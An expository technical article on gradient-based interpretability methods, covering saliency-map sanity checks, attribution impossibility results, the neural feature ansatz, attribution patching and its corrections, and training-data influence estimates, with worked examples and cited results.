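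Reasonable methods can disagree even when they use the same baseline. Suppose a network outputs the smaller of its two inputs, and the inputs change from a baseline of (0, 0) to (1, 3). Integrated gradients gives all the credit to the first input. A method that changes one input at a time and averages over both orders gives each input half. Sundararajan and colleagues admit that preferring one result to the other seems somewhat subjective.

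### Does the map change when the network does?

A map that explains what a network has learned should change if that learning is removed. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) tested this in two ways in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*. First, they replaced a trained network's weights with random ones, layer by layer from the output back, and compared the maps before and after. Second, they trained a network on shuffled labels until it had memorised more than 95% of them. Such a network has learned nothing about the real relation between images and labels, so its maps should differ from those of a normally trained network.

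They applied the weight test to Inception v3, a large ImageNet classifier, and both tests to small networks trained on handwritten digits and pictures of clothing. The methods included GradCAM, which uses gradients at the last convolutional layer, and guided backpropagation, which changes the backward pass to also discard negative error signals at every ReLU. This change produces cleaner pictures.

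| Method | Map after randomising the weights | Map after training on shuffled labels |
|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | Changes | Changes substantially |
| GradCAM | Changes | Changes, with more scattered regions |
| Gradient times input, integrated gradients | Signs change, but the object stays visible | Signs change, but the object stays visible |
| Guided backpropagation | Hardly changes | Changes somewhat, but still highlights the digit |

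With integrated gradients, the outline of a bird was still visible after several blocks of Inception v3 had random weights. The method multiplies gradients by the input, so the picture of the bird enters the map whatever the gradients are. For a linear model with random weights, the plain gradient is white noise, while gradient times input is a noisy copy of the image. Convolutions have a similar effect. Adebayo and colleagues show that even a single convolutional layer followed by a ReLU can produce maps that look like the output of an edge detector, a standard image filter that involves no trained model.

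Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, reply that the choice of images may have caused some of these failures. A picture of a digit contains only the digit, so a method could correctly highlight it for both a trained network and a random one. They designed tasks in which the highlighting should differ between the two networks. In one, each picture combined two ImageNet photographs, such as an espresso and a baboon, and only one determined the label. Guided backpropagation and plain gradients each highlighted both photographs for a random network but only the espresso for a trained one. Yona and Greenfeld conclude that the weight test gives no reason to prefer plain gradients.

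The reply shows that guided backpropagation can depend on the weights, but its evidence is mostly example maps judged by eye, a method Adebayo and colleagues had warned against. If a photograph contains one obvious object and the map looks the same for a trained and an untrained network, the map still can't be evidence that the network has learned anything. A difference between the two maps wouldn't show much either, because a map can change with the weights and still highlight the wrong pixels.

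### Changing the map without changing the answers

Srinivas and Fleuret (2020), in *Rethinking the Role of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Model Interpretability*, show that two classifiers can give identical probabilities for every possible input and still have completely different saliency maps. Take any function g(x) of the input and add it to every logit. The softmax then gives

exp(zₖ + g) / Σᵢ exp(zᵢ + g) = exp(g) exp(zₖ) / (exp(g) Σᵢ exp(zᵢ)) = pₖ

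so the probabilities stay the same. But the gradient of each logit changes from ∇zₖ to ∇zₖ + ∇g, and g can be anything. The table shows the effect of adding 5x₂ to both logits in the worked example.

| Quantity | Original | With 5x₂ added to both logits |
|---|---|---|
| Logits | (0.8, −0.05) | (−4.2, −5.05) |
| Probabilities | (0.7, 0.3) | (0.7, 0.3) |
| Gradient of the first logit | (0.3, −0.2) | (0.3, 4.8) |
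| Gradient of the first logit minus the second | (0.3, −0.25) | (0.3, −0.25) |
| Gradient of the loss | (0.21, −0.175) | (0.21, −0.175) |

In the altered network, the first logit's map makes the second input look 16 times as important as the first. *A Vulnerability of Attribution Methods Using Pre-Softmax Scores* (2023) makes such a change to VGG19, an ImageNet classifier. The GradCAM-style heatmaps computed from logits then highlighted the upper left corner whatever the picture showed, while those computed from probabilities didn't change.

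The argument shows that the gradient of a single logit need not reflect how the network tells classes apart. It doesn't refute saliency maps in general, because adding g doesn't change the gradients of the loss, the probabilities or the difference between two logits. It also shows that a network can give correct answers despite a misleading g, but not that ordinary training adds one.

Switching to probabilities creates another problem, because the gradient of pₖ is pₖ(∇zₖ − Σᵢ pᵢ∇zᵢ), which shrinks towards zero as the network becomes certain of class k. This may help explain why many researchers still use logits. *A Backdoor-based Explainable AI Benchmark for High Fidelity Evaluation of Attributions* (2024) reports that gradient-based maps and integrated gradients locate the relevant region better when computed from logits. *Pre or Post-Softmax Scores in Gradient-based Attribution Methods,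 What is Best?* (2023) argues for probabilities if they are the output that matters. The difference between the logits of two classes avoids both problems, since g cancels and the softmax doesn't shrink the gradient, but it only explains why the network scores one class higher than the other.

Logit gradients often look sensible even though they can be arbitrary. Srinivas and Fleuret suggest this is because a logit also acts as a rough model of what its class looks like. If exp(zₖ(x)) is proportional to the joint probability of image x and class k, Bayes' rule gives exactly the softmax, and the logit's gradient shows which changes would make the image more typical of class k. When they trained networks to bring this implied model closer to the real data, the gradients became more structured. When they trained networks to move it further away, the gradients became less structured. On small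 photographs in 100 classes, the training that brought the model closer lowered accuracy from 78.0% to 72.2%. A clear outline of a dog in a saliency map may therefore show that the network has learned what dogs look like, not which parts of the picture decided the answer.

### What completeness cannot guarantee

Complete attribution scores add up to the change in output from the baseline, but they show little about what would happen if a feature changed. Two one-input models illustrate this. The first is F(x) = x/2. The second rises from 0 to 2 as x goes from 0 to 1, then falls to 1 at x = 2. With a baseline of 0 and an input of 2, both outputs change from 0 to 1, so every complete method gives x a score of 1 in both models. Yet raising x slightly above 2 raises the first output and lowers the second, a difference that shows up in the plain gradients, which are 0.5 and −1.

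*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) generalizes this to methods that are complete and linear. Linear here means that if a model is a sum of separate functions, one for each feature, each feature's score depends only on that feature's function. Integrated gradients meets both conditions, and so does SHAP, a widely used method that averages the effect of adding a feature to different sets of other features.

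Suppose a user wants to know which of two ways a model behaves near an input, such as whether raising a feature raises or lowers the output. The theorem shows that, whatever rule the user applies to the scores, the worst-case chances of correctly identifying each behaviour add up to at most one, which is no better than guessing. The proof keeps a model fixed near the input and changes it further away, towards the baseline, to give the feature any chosen score. This only requires a class of models flexible enough to include the changed versions, as ReLU networks of moderate size are.

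Because this is a worst-case result, trained networks could behave better. Bilodeau and colleagues trained ten networks on each of five tables of records and three image datasets. They changed one feature at a time by up to 10% of its range and tested how well the feature's score predicted whether the output would rise or fall, and whether it would change much at all. SHAP and integrated gradients were close to guessing in almost every case. Plain gradients sometimes did much better on the tables. On images, where each feature was a single pixel, all the methods they tried were close to guessing.

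The plain gradient is a derivative, so it always shows how the output responds to small enough changes in a feature, but it gives no guarantee about larger ones. The reliable way to test larger changes is to change the feature and run the model again. Bilodeau and colleagues calculate that for ten features, about 20,000 runs would detect, without false alarms, more than 90% of the cases where a 5% change in a feature's value moves the output by over 1%. The calculation assumes a known limit on how fast the output can change.

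### Pixels that matter in other images

Even an accurate gradient can highlight parts of an image that the network isn't using. Shah, Jain and Netrapalli (2021), in *Do Input Gradients Highlight Discriminative Features?*, first tested whether pixels with large gradients are more useful for telling classes apart:

1. Train a network and rank the pixels of every image by the size of their gradients.
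2. Make two copies of the dataset. One keeps only the top k% of each image's pixels, the other only the bottom k%, and the rest become zero.
3. Train a new network on each copy and subtract the second network's accuracy from the first's.

A positive difference means that pixels with large gradients are more useful. The difference was positive for simple networks on house numbers, but on pictures of clothing it was often no better than for a random ranking. For ResNets on CIFAR-10 and a ten-class version of ImageNet, it was negative whenever the copies kept less than 40% of the pixels, so the pixels with the smallest gradients were more useful.

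Adversarially trained networks did much better. This training uses inputs with small changes chosen to make the network fail, so that it learns to resist them. On all four datasets, large gradients in these networks marked pixels that were more useful, and the advantage grew with the size of the changes used in training.

Shah and colleagues acknowledge that nobody knows which pixels the original network used, which weakens the test. A new network may find information in pixels that the first one ignored. The pattern of surviving pixels could also reveal something about the label, because the first network's prediction influences the ranking.

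They therefore built a dataset where the relevant part of each image is known. Each image has two blocks, one above the other. One block contains a handwritten 0 or 1, which determines the label, and the other contains a meaningless square pattern. The digit is at the top in half of the images. Networks reached 99.99% accuracy, and blanking out the square pattern almost never changed their predictions. Yet the gradients of ordinary networks highlighted both blocks, while those of adversarially trained networks highlighted only the digit.

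Shah and colleagues call this feature leakage, meaning that the map for one image also shows where useful features appear in other images. When they put the digit at the top in every image, ordinary gradients highlighted only the top block. They also prove that leakage can occur in a simple case where inputs have ten positions, the signal appears in one of the first five, and the last five never matter. A very wide network with one hidden layer can learn this task in a way that makes its gradient the same size at all of the first five positions and zero at the last five, wherever the signal is.

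These gradients correctly measure sensitivity, since a network that looks for digits in both places may well respond to a small change in either. But they will mislead a user who wants to know why the network gave this answer for this image. The gradient in the proof correctly shows which positions the network uses across the whole dataset.

### Averaging gradients over a dataset

The average gradient outer product is designed for questions about the whole dataset. Let gᵢ be the gradient of the output with respect to the input for example i, written as a row of d numbers. The average over n examples is the d × d matrix

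G = (1/n) Σᵢ gᵢᵀgᵢ

If the network has several outputs, G is the sum of the matrices for each output. Each diagonal entry is the average squared gradient of one input number, and the other entries show which inputs affect the output together. For any unit vector v, vGvᵀ is the average squared rate at which the output changes along v. The leading eigenvectors of G are therefore the directions to which the output is most sensitive (Mallinar, Beaglehole and colleagues, 2024, *Emergence in non-neural models*). Researchers can also compute G for a hidden layer, using gradients with respect to the activation that enters it.

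Radhakrishnan, Beaglehole and colleagues (2022), in *Mechanism of feature learning in deep fully connected networks and kernel machines*, propose that this matrix also describes what a layer has learned. Their neural feature ansatz (an ansatz is an educated guess at the form of an answer) links G to the layer's weights W. In the general form that later papers use, it states that after training

WWᵀ ∝ Gˢ

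for some positive power s. The diagonal entries of WWᵀ are the squared lengths of the weights leaving each input. The ansatz therefore implies that a trained layer gives large weights to the directions that most affect the final output.

The relation held well in many experiments. Radhakrishnan and colleagues trained networks with five hidden layers on 121 tabular datasets, and the median correlation between the two matrices was above 0.85. In the first layers of networks that classified faces by traits such as smiling or wearing a necktie, the correlation was at least 0.97.

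Some of this agreement is built in. By the chain rule, the gradient at a layer's input is eᵢWᵀ, where eᵢ is the derivative of the network's output with respect to the layer's output. Therefore

G = WKWᵀ, where K = (1/n) Σᵢ eᵢᵀeᵢ

and G contains the weights by construction. Beaglehole, Mitliagkas and Agarwala (2024), in *Feature learning as alignment*, measured how much the rest contributes. In a network trained on a simple synthetic task, the similarity between WWᵀ and G was 0.93. When they replaced K with a matrix that had the same eigenvalues but random directions, it fell to 0.53. Training had therefore aligned the weights with the error signals, but about half of the maximum similarity would have been there anyway.

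### Why weights and gradients match

For networks without non-linear functions, there is a proof. Tansley, Massart and Cartis (2025), in *On the Neural Feature Ansatz for Deep Neural Networks*, consider f(x) = xW₁W₂…W_L and assume that neighbouring layers start out balanced, meaning W₁ᵀW₁ = W₂W₂ᵀ and so on. Training in very small steps preserves this balance. With two layers,

G = W₁W₂W₂ᵀW₁ᵀ = W₁W₁ᵀW₁W₁ᵀ = (W₁W₁ᵀ)²

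so the ansatz holds with s = 1/2. Each additional layer contributes another factor of W₁W₁ᵀ, which gives s = 1/L for L layers. If the layers don't start out balanced, weight decay, a penalty that steadily pulls weights towards zero, makes them balanced over time. But a linear network has the same gradient for every input, so this proof can't explain what averaging does in other networks.

The ansatz can fail for ReLU networks. Tansley and colleagues give the example of ReLU(x₁) + ReLU(x₂), which a network can compute exactly with two hidden units, one for each input. WWᵀ is then the identity matrix. If the inputs are spread evenly around zero, G has 1/2 on the diagonal and 1/4 elsewhere, and no positive power of it is proportional to the identity. But the Pearson correlation between the entries of the two matrices is exactly 1, because scaling all the entries of a matrix or adding the same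 constant to them doesn't affect it. The high correlations in experiments are therefore weaker evidence for the ansatz than they seem.

Boix-Adsera, Mallinar and colleagues (2025), in *The Features at Convergence Theorem*, derive a rival formula that must hold whenever training with weight decay has converged. At that point the weight gradient, including the penalty, is zero:

λW + (1/n) Σᵢ xᵢᵀδᵢ = 0

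where λ is the strength of the weight decay, xᵢ the activation that enters the layer and δᵢ the error signal for example i. Solving for W and multiplying on the right by Wᵀ gives

WWᵀ = −(1/(nλ)) Σᵢ xᵢᵀ(δᵢWᵀ)

The term in brackets is the gradient of the loss with respect to the layer's input. The ansatz multiplies each gradient by itself, while the theorem multiplies the loss gradient by the activation. Adding the same function to every logit would not change these loss gradients but could change G completely.

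In networks with five hidden layers trained on MNIST and CIFAR-10, the theorem's formula generally matched the weights more closely than the ansatz did. This is expected, because the formula is exact at convergence, so a good match mostly confirms that training had nearly converged. A more informative result comes from settings that Boix-Adsera and colleagues constructed, where the ansatz's prediction was nearly uncorrelated with the true weights. In practice, the two formulas often work equally well. The researchers used each one to supply features to a kernel machine, a method that predicts from similarities between examples and can't learn features by itself. Over 120 tabular datasets, average accuracy was 85.2% with the theorem, 85.1% with the ansatz and 83.7% with neither.

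### Why an average can succeed where a single map fails

A single gradient can be zero because of saturation, and it can highlight a place where the evidence is missing. Over many examples, some inputs will lie where the output isn't flat, and features that the network repeatedly uses will accumulate in the average. Since the average is of squared gradients, a pixel that raises the output in one image and lowers it in another still contributes. In the ten-position example, G would correctly mark the first five positions and leave out the last five.

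The average can also reveal learning before accuracy improves. Mallinar and colleagues trained a kernel machine on addition modulo 61, where numbers wrap around to zero after 60. They repeatedly fitted the machine, computed G, and used G to rescale the inputs. Accuracy on new sums stayed near zero for the first eight rounds, then jumped to 100%. During those eight rounds, G was developing regular diagonal stripes. Neural networks that learned the task developed similar stripes in their weights. Random matrices with the same kind of stripes also made the task easy, so the pattern matters more than the exact values.

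If training has added a misleading function to all the logits, averaging doesn't remove that function's gradient. Small, rapid oscillations in the output can also dominate G. Tansley and colleagues give the example cos(n²x₁)/n + x₂, where n is large. With n = 100, changing x₁ never moves the output by more than 0.02, but the slope along x₁ can reach 100, so G ranks x₁ far above x₂. Averaging over pixels also requires the same feature to appear in roughly the same place in every image. No average can explain why the network gave a particular answer for one image.

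Radhakrishnan and colleagues combined the average with a direct test. They trained a network to detect lipstick in photographs of faces, and it was right 90.8% of the time. The diagonal of G highlighted the eyes. Replacing the lips in every test image with those of one person reduced accuracy by only 3.7 percentage points, while replacing the highlighted eye region reduced it by 27.2 points. The network had probably learned that people who wear lipstick often wear eye make-up as well.

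## How well do gradients predict the effect of changing an activation?

Replacing the eyes in photographs of faces showed that the lipstick detector depended on them. Researchers can run the same kind of test inside a network by replacing one of its activations and measuring how the output changes. This is activation patching, also known as causal mediation. It uses two inputs that differ in one respect. For example, "Mary and John went to the store. John gave a drink to" should continue with "Mary", but if Mary gives the drink, the answer is "John". A test of one attention head on this name task has three steps:

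1. Run the model on the second prompt and store the head's output.
2. Run the model on the first prompt, but replace the head's output with the stored one and let the later layers recompute.
3. Measure the change in a score, such as the logit of "Mary" minus the logit of "John".

Replacing an activation a with a + d changes the score M by exactly M(a + d) − M(a). Measuring this effect takes a separate forward pass for each component, which soon requires too much compute as the number of components grows. *AtP* (Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues, 2024) counts 2.7 billion neuron activations for a single prompt of 1,024 tokens in Chinchilla, a language model with 70 billion parameters.

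Attribution patching estimates all these effects at once, using a straight-line approximation:

M(a + d) − M(a) ≈ g·d

where g is the gradient of the score with respect to the activation. One backward pass produces g for every activation in the model, so two forward passes and one backward pass replace billions of runs.

The approximation fails when the score curves between the old value and the new one. Suppose the score is tanh(a), an S-shaped function that levels off near 1, and patching moves a from 3 to 0. The score changes by −0.995, but the slope at 3 is only 0.0099, so the estimate is about −0.03. An activation that determines the whole output therefore looks irrelevant. Integrated gradients avoids this problem, which is called saturation. Taking the gradient at 0 instead doesn't help, because the slope there is 1 and the estimate becomes −3.

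### A poor fit that still finds circuits

*Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery* (Syed, Rager and Conmy, 2023) uses the estimate to find circuits, the small parts of a model that carry out a particular task. Its method, edge attribution patching, scores the connections between components instead of the components themselves, and keeps the connections with the largest estimated effects. The paper tests the method on three tasks whose circuits other researchers had already identified. On two of them, it separated the circuit's connections from the rest better than ACDC, a much slower search that uses exact patching.

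Yet the estimates themselves were poor. On a task about completing the documentation of computer code, they explained only 27% of the variation in the exact effects (R² = 0.27), and they tended to be about twice as large. Both results can hold because finding a circuit only requires the right connections to rank above the others. The invented numbers below also have an R² of 0.27:

| Connection | Exact effect | Estimate |
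|---|---|---|
| A | 1.0 | 0.3 |
| B | 0.9 | 3.0 |
| C | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| D | 0 | 0.1 |
| E | 0 | 0 |
| F | 0 | 0.05 |

The estimate for B is more than three times too large, and the estimates for A and C are far too small, but keeping the top three connections still selects the right ones.

Syed and colleagues also took their reference circuits from earlier researchers' analyses, which they call imperfect. Outscoring ACDC therefore doesn't mean the estimates are better than exact effects. In fact, running ACDC on the connections their method had kept improved the results.

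The accuracy of the estimates also depends on the score. Some researchers use the KL divergence, which measures how far the patched model's predictions are from the original ones. Before patching, the KL divergence is at its minimum of zero, so its gradient is zero and every estimated effect is zero too.

### Why important components get missed

Researchers who need only a short list of components can rank them by estimated effect, then patch the top ones to measure their exact effects. This removes overestimated components from the list but doesn't find those the ranking missed. Kramár and colleagues therefore looked for components with large effects but small estimates, and found two common causes of these underestimates.

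Saturated attention is one case where gradients predict poorly. When a token already receives nearly all of a head's attention, the softmax is almost flat, like tanh at 3. Patching a query or key may redirect the attention completely even though the gradient predicts almost no change. Kramár and colleagues recompute the softmax exactly with the patched query or key, and use the gradient only for the rest of the model. Doing this for all queries and keys takes less compute than two forward passes.

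The other cause is cancellation. A component can affect the output directly through the residual stream and indirectly through later layers. Suppose the direct effect is 1.0 and the indirect effect is −0.8, for a total of 0.2. If the gradient overestimates the indirect effect by a quarter, the estimated total is zero. To prevent this, Kramár and colleagues repeat the backward pass once for each layer, blocking the gradient through that layer, and average the absolute values of the estimates. Blocking the layer that carries the indirect effect gives an estimate of 1.0, so the average is above zero.

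In tests on the attention layers of Pythia 12B, most of the improvement came from recomputing the softmax. Both corrections may still miss some components, so the paper also describes a statistical check. Patching random groups of the unverified components puts a limit on how large a missed effect is likely to be.

### Curvature in the rest of the network

A more general way to reduce the error is to account for curvature. Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, add the next term of the approximation:

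M(a + d) − M(a) ≈ g·d + ½dᵀHd

The Hessian H is a table of second derivatives that describes how the gradient changes as the activation changes. Building the whole table would take a lot of computation, but differentiating g·d once more gives the product Hd directly.

The curvature could come from the patched neuron's own activation function or from the layers after it. Across three model families, Zhang and Wang found that the curvature through the whole network was 2 to 66 times the neuron's own, and the two were almost uncorrelated (r = 0.04). Correcting the estimate with the neuron's own curvature made it much worse, with errors above 750%. They conclude that most of the error comes from how the rest of the network responds. Their comparison covers neurons in feed-forward layers, so it is compatible with the findings on saturated attention, which concern queries and keys.

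Zhang and Wang identify untrustworthy estimates by dividing the size of the curvature term by the size of the first-order estimate. In the tanh example, the curvature term is −0.088 and this reliability score is about 3, far above their suggested threshold of 0.3. On Pythia-410M, that threshold flagged 89% of the estimates with errors above 50%, but nearly two-thirds of the flagged estimates were false alarms.

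Adding the curvature term in the tanh example changes the estimate only from −0.03 to −0.12, because the curvature is also measured on the flat part of the curve. Splitting the change into five equal steps, and recomputing the gradient and curvature term at each, gives −0.98. The table shows the error of both versions on real models, averaged over the five components with the largest exact effects and expressed as a percentage of the range of exact effects.

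| Model and task | First-order estimate | One correction | Five corrected steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, names | 18.1% | 12.0% | 3.0% |
| Pythia-410M, names | 22.3% | 47.5% | 18.0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, names | 19.8% | 8.4% | 3.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, facts | 53.2% | 50.5% | 48.7% |
| Gemma 2 9B, facts | 60.8% | 57.0% | 56.9% |

The 82% reduction in error that the paper highlights is for the name task on Llama. When the models completed factual statements, the error fell by only 6 to 8%. With enough steps, both this method and integrated gradients should approach the exact effect. But on facts in the smaller Gemma 2 2B, five corrected steps left an error of 40.7% and ten steps of integrated gradients left 40.6%. Because the two methods left nearly the same large error, much of it may come from something other than curvature, such as a mismatch between the patch whose effect they estimate and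 the one the researchers measured.

The correction also removes the main advantage of attribution patching, which is that it saves computation. Since d differs between components, each one needs its own curvature term, which takes one forward and two backward passes, while exact patching takes a single forward pass per component. The reliability score needs the same passes because it uses the same curvature term. The analysis is therefore more useful for explaining the error than for saving computation.

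### Measuring a few effects exactly

Zhang, Zheng and Wang (2026), in *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements*, use the computation for exact patching instead. They found that on a single prompt, the errors for many neurons in a layer have the same sign. Their method patches a sample of neurons with small, medium and large estimates, finds the median error, and corrects the estimates for all the unpatched neurons by that amount. It uses the remaining computation to patch the neurons with the largest estimates.

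With 256 measurements per layer, the average error on Gemma 2 9B was 17 to 26% lower than when the same time was used to measure only the neurons with the largest estimates. On a model with 32 billion parameters, it was 14 to 18% lower. But the sample must be representative, because using the median error of the neurons with the largest estimates made the results worse in eight of nine tests.

Errors can also recur across prompts. Zhang and colleagues measured the errors in the estimates for some attention heads on one set of prompts, then used them to correct those heads' average estimates on new prompts. This reduced the error by 75 to 79% for factual statements, but raised it by 52% for the name task on one of the two models.

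The plain estimate is also more reliable for some models than for others. In *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?*, Wulff and Cangelosi (2026) studied two models that control robots using camera images and a written instruction. They altered the instruction, such as by changing "left" to "right", and patched the layers that generate the robot's movements. The correlation between estimated and exact effects was 0.946 for GR00T N1.7, but 0.089 for π0.5, which is not significantly different from zero. The worst errors came from instructions with reversed directions, for which the estimate in several layers was close to zero or slightly positive while the exact effect was strongly negative. Leaving out these instructions raised the correlation only to 0.097. The models differ in too many ways for the comparison to show why the estimate works for one and not the other.

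### Large activations and large effects

Even a rough estimate of an activation's effect can be more informative than the activation's size. Many researchers break activations into interpretable parts with a sparse autoencoder, a network that rebuilds each activation from a few directions in a large learned dictionary. Its training usually penalises the distance between the original and rebuilt activations, so errors of the same length count equally, regardless of how they affect the model's output.

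In *Features that Make a Difference*, Olmo, Wilson and colleagues (2024) found that such errors can have very different consequences. The effect of a change on the loss varied by up to a factor of 1,000 depending on the direction of the change. The length of a random change only weakly predicted its effect. The gradient estimate was generally a better predictor, especially for small changes and in later layers.

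They therefore altered a type of sparse autoencoder that keeps only the k strongest directions for each activation. Their version ranks direction i by

zᵢ(1 + β|vᵢ·g|)

where zᵢ is the direction's strength in this activation, vᵢ the direction itself, g the gradient of the loss and β a constant. They set β to 100,000, but typical values of |vᵢ·g| were around 0.000025, so the gradient term is only about 2.5 times as large as the 1 beside it.

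In GPT-2, adding one of the resulting directions to an activation raised the probability of its associated tokens, on average, more than five times as much as adding a direction found by the standard method. Human raters found the two kinds of directions about equally interpretable. However, the gradient depends on the token that actually comes next, so the selection uses information the model didn't have when it computed the activation. Olmo and colleagues also warn that the loss may be nearly flat close to an activation, in which case the gradient would miss directions that matter for larger changes.

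### Changing the backward pass

Another approach keeps the single backward pass but changes its rules. *RelP* (Rezaei Jafari, Eberle and colleagues, 2025) takes the new rules from layer-wise relevance propagation, an older method for explaining classifiers. At an activation function, it uses the ratio of output to input instead of the slope. In the tanh example, the ratio is 0.995/3, or 0.332, so the estimate for moving from 3 to 0 is exact, but only because the new value is zero. For a move from 3 to 1, the estimate would be −0.66, while the true change is −0.23. RelP also treats the attention proportions and the rescaling factors as constants.

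On the name task, RelP raised the correlation with exact effects for GPT-2 Large's feed-forward layers from 0.006 to 0.956, using the same amount of compute as attribution patching. The gains were smaller for attention layers, possibly because the backward pass treats attention proportions as constant and so ignores how a component changes where later heads attend. *RelP* also reports circuits about as good as those from ten steps of integrated gradients, and *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) uses RelP as a direct replacement for integrated gradients.

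### When the exact effect is misleading

These comparisons use exact patching as the ground truth. Exact patching gives the true effect of one intervention, but that effect may not show how the model produces its answer. *Correcting Gradient-Based Circuit Localization via Interaction-Aware Backpropagation* (Edin, Christensen and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the problem with a firing squad in which two soldiers shoot a prisoner and either shot would be fatal. Stopping only one soldier doesn't save the prisoner, so testing them one at a time suggests that neither is responsible.

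The same thing happens in attention layers. Suppose a head divides its attention equally between two tokens whose value is 1 and ignores a third whose value is 0, so its output is 1. Removing either token's attention score shifts its share to the other token, and the output stays at 1. Removing both shifts the attention to the third token, and the output falls to 0. Exact patching of one score at a time and the gradient both give each score an effect of zero, so they agree perfectly but miss the output's dependence on the two scores together. Edin and colleagues found cases close to this pattern in every input they examined.

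Their method, GIM, tries to estimate the effect of changing several interacting parts together. Its backward pass makes three changes:

- It flattens the softmax, so that the effects of similar tokens no longer cancel.
- It holds the rescaling factors constant, because rescaling can also compensate for a missing component.
- It halves the gradient where the model multiplies two quantities that depend on the same activation. For 4x × 5x at x = 3, the gradient predicts a fall of 360 when x drops to zero, although the product is only 180.

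Zhang and Wang found GIM less accurate than plain attribution patching for individual components in 12 of 13 tests, which is not surprising because GIM is meant to estimate joint effects. It did much better on a benchmark of whole circuits from *MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and Wiegreffe, 2025). The benchmark keeps a growing share of a model's connections, replaces the rest with activations from another prompt, and measures how much of the model's performance remains. On one of its two scores, GIM averaged 2.13, compared with 1.56 for the best version of integrated gradients and 0.93 for edge attribution patching.

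A circuit that matched the whole model at every size would score about one. Circuits score higher than that when they do the task better than the model, because they leave out parts that work against the right answer. Such a circuit does not describe the model accurately. On the other score, which measures how closely the circuit's performance matches the model's, GIM did only about as well as integrated gradients. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025) reports that combining several methods and filtering out components with unstable effects worked particularly well in a later competition on the benchmark.

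A circuit can also match the model's performance and still be incomplete. In the firing squad example, one soldier is enough to kill the prisoner, so a circuit containing only that soldier passes the test. Researchers can detect that parts are missing by removing the circuit and checking whether the rest of the model still does the task, just as the other soldier would still fire if the first were removed.

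Finding the components that matter doesn't show what they compute, either. MIB has a separate test of whether a method can find where a model represents a particular quantity. On that test, sparse autoencoder features were no better than ordinary neurons.

The choice of prompts and score also limits what patching can find. In the name task, swapping the names reveals the parts of the model that distinguish Mary from John. Other parts may detect that the next word should be a name, but their activations are nearly the same for both prompts, so patching them changes almost nothing.

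## What does an example's gradient say about what a model would learn from it?

Attribution patching uses a gradient to estimate what would happen if an activation changed. The same straight-line approximation can estimate what would happen if the weights changed, as they do in training. If g is the gradient of the loss on a training example and η is the learning rate, one step of gradient descent moves the weights by −ηg. The loss on another example, whose gradient is g′, then changes by about

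−η g·g′

Training on one example lowers the loss on another if their gradients point in similar directions, and raises it if they point in opposite directions.

For a linear layer that processes one vector from each example, the weight gradients are xᵀδ and x′ᵀδ′, so

g·g′ = Σⱼₖ (xⱼδₖ)(x′ⱼδ′ₖ) = (x·x′)(δ·δ′)

The dot product is therefore the similarity of the inputs times the similarity of the error signals. *Estimating Training Data Influence by Tracing Gradient Descent* (Pruthi, Liu and colleagues, 2020) uses this formula to save computation. A layer with 1,000 inputs and 4,000 outputs needs about 5,000 multiplications instead of four million. For two texts, the layer's dot product is the sum of these products over every pair of tokens, one from each text. The dot product for the whole network is the sum over its layers.

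### Similar inputs, opposing errors

The small network from the beginning illustrates both factors. It takes one step, with η = 0.1, on the input (2, −1), whose correct class is the second. The biases add δ·δ′ to the dot product, so the total is (x·x′ + 1)(δ·δ′).

| Other example | x·x′ + 1 | δ·δ′ | Predicted change in its loss | Actual change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (2, 0), second class correct | 5 | 0.90 | −0.45 | −0.39 |
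| (2, 0), first class correct | 5 | −0.50 | +0.25 | +0.31 |
| (−1, 2), second class correct | −3 | 0.43 | +0.13 | +0.15 |

The input (2, 0) resembles the training input, so the step helps if the two have the same label. If their labels differ, the error signals oppose each other, and the step does harm because the inputs are alike. In the last row the labels agree, but the step still does harm because the inputs point in nearly opposite directions.

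The predictions have the right signs but are off by up to about a fifth, because the loss doesn't change linearly over the step. With a step one tenth as long, the predicted change for the second row is 0.0248 and the actual change is 0.0254.

### Adding up a training run

TracIn, the method that Pruthi and colleagues propose, applies this to a whole training run. Ideally, it would add up how much the loss on a test example fell at every step that used a given training example. If each step used one example, the scores of all the training examples would add up to the total fall in the test loss. But this requires choosing the test example before training starts. The practical version replaces each fall with its estimate, computed at a few saved copies of the weights, called checkpoints:

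TracIn(z, z′) = Σᵢ ηᵢ g(wᵢ, z)·g(wᵢ, z′)

where g(wᵢ, z) is the gradient for example z at checkpoint i.

On a small network for handwritten digits, the estimates for single steps had a correlation of 0.978 with the actual changes in loss. Pruthi and colleagues also gave 10% of the images in CIFAR-10 wrong labels and ranked every image by its influence on its own loss. More than 80% of the mislabelled images were in the top fifth of the ranking, compared with less than half for two older methods. However, an example's influence on itself is the squared length of its gradient, added up over checkpoints, so the test shows that wrong labels produce large gradients, but not that TracIn can predict how one example affects another.

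Large gradients can also distort the scores. A misclassified example has a large error signal, so it can seem to influence many unrelated predictions. *Unlearning Traces the Influential Training Data of Language Models* (2024) describes a common remedy, which is to replace the dot product with cosine similarity.

Pruthi and colleagues point out that the checkpoint formula can also score examples that were never in the training data. Such a score estimates what the model would have learned from the example, so a high score doesn't prove that an example affected the model.

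### Correcting for curvature

Influence functions, which come from statistics, ask what would happen if someone removed an example and trained the model to convergence again. At the minimum of the average loss over n examples, the gradients cancel out. Without one of them, the minimum moves by about H⁻¹g/n, where H is the Hessian of the average loss with respect to the weights. The loss on the other example therefore rises by about

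g′·(H⁻¹g) / n

Dividing by the curvature can reverse the ranking of training examples. Suppose a model has two weights, and the loss has a curvature of 0.1 along the first and 10 along the second. The test gradient is (1, 1), and two training examples have gradients of (1, 0) and (0, 5). Their dot products with the test gradient are 1 and 5, so the second example seems more influential. Dividing each component by its curvature changes the scores to 10 and 0.5. Removing the first example would affect the test loss more because the other examples hardly constrain the first weight.

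The two scores measure different things. In *Which Influence Are We Estimating?*, Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026) compared them on a simple image classifier whose loss has a single minimum, so they could compute the Hessian accurately. The curvature-corrected ranking was nearly uncorrelated with the ranking by the effect of one step. Disagreement between two methods therefore doesn't show that either is wrong.

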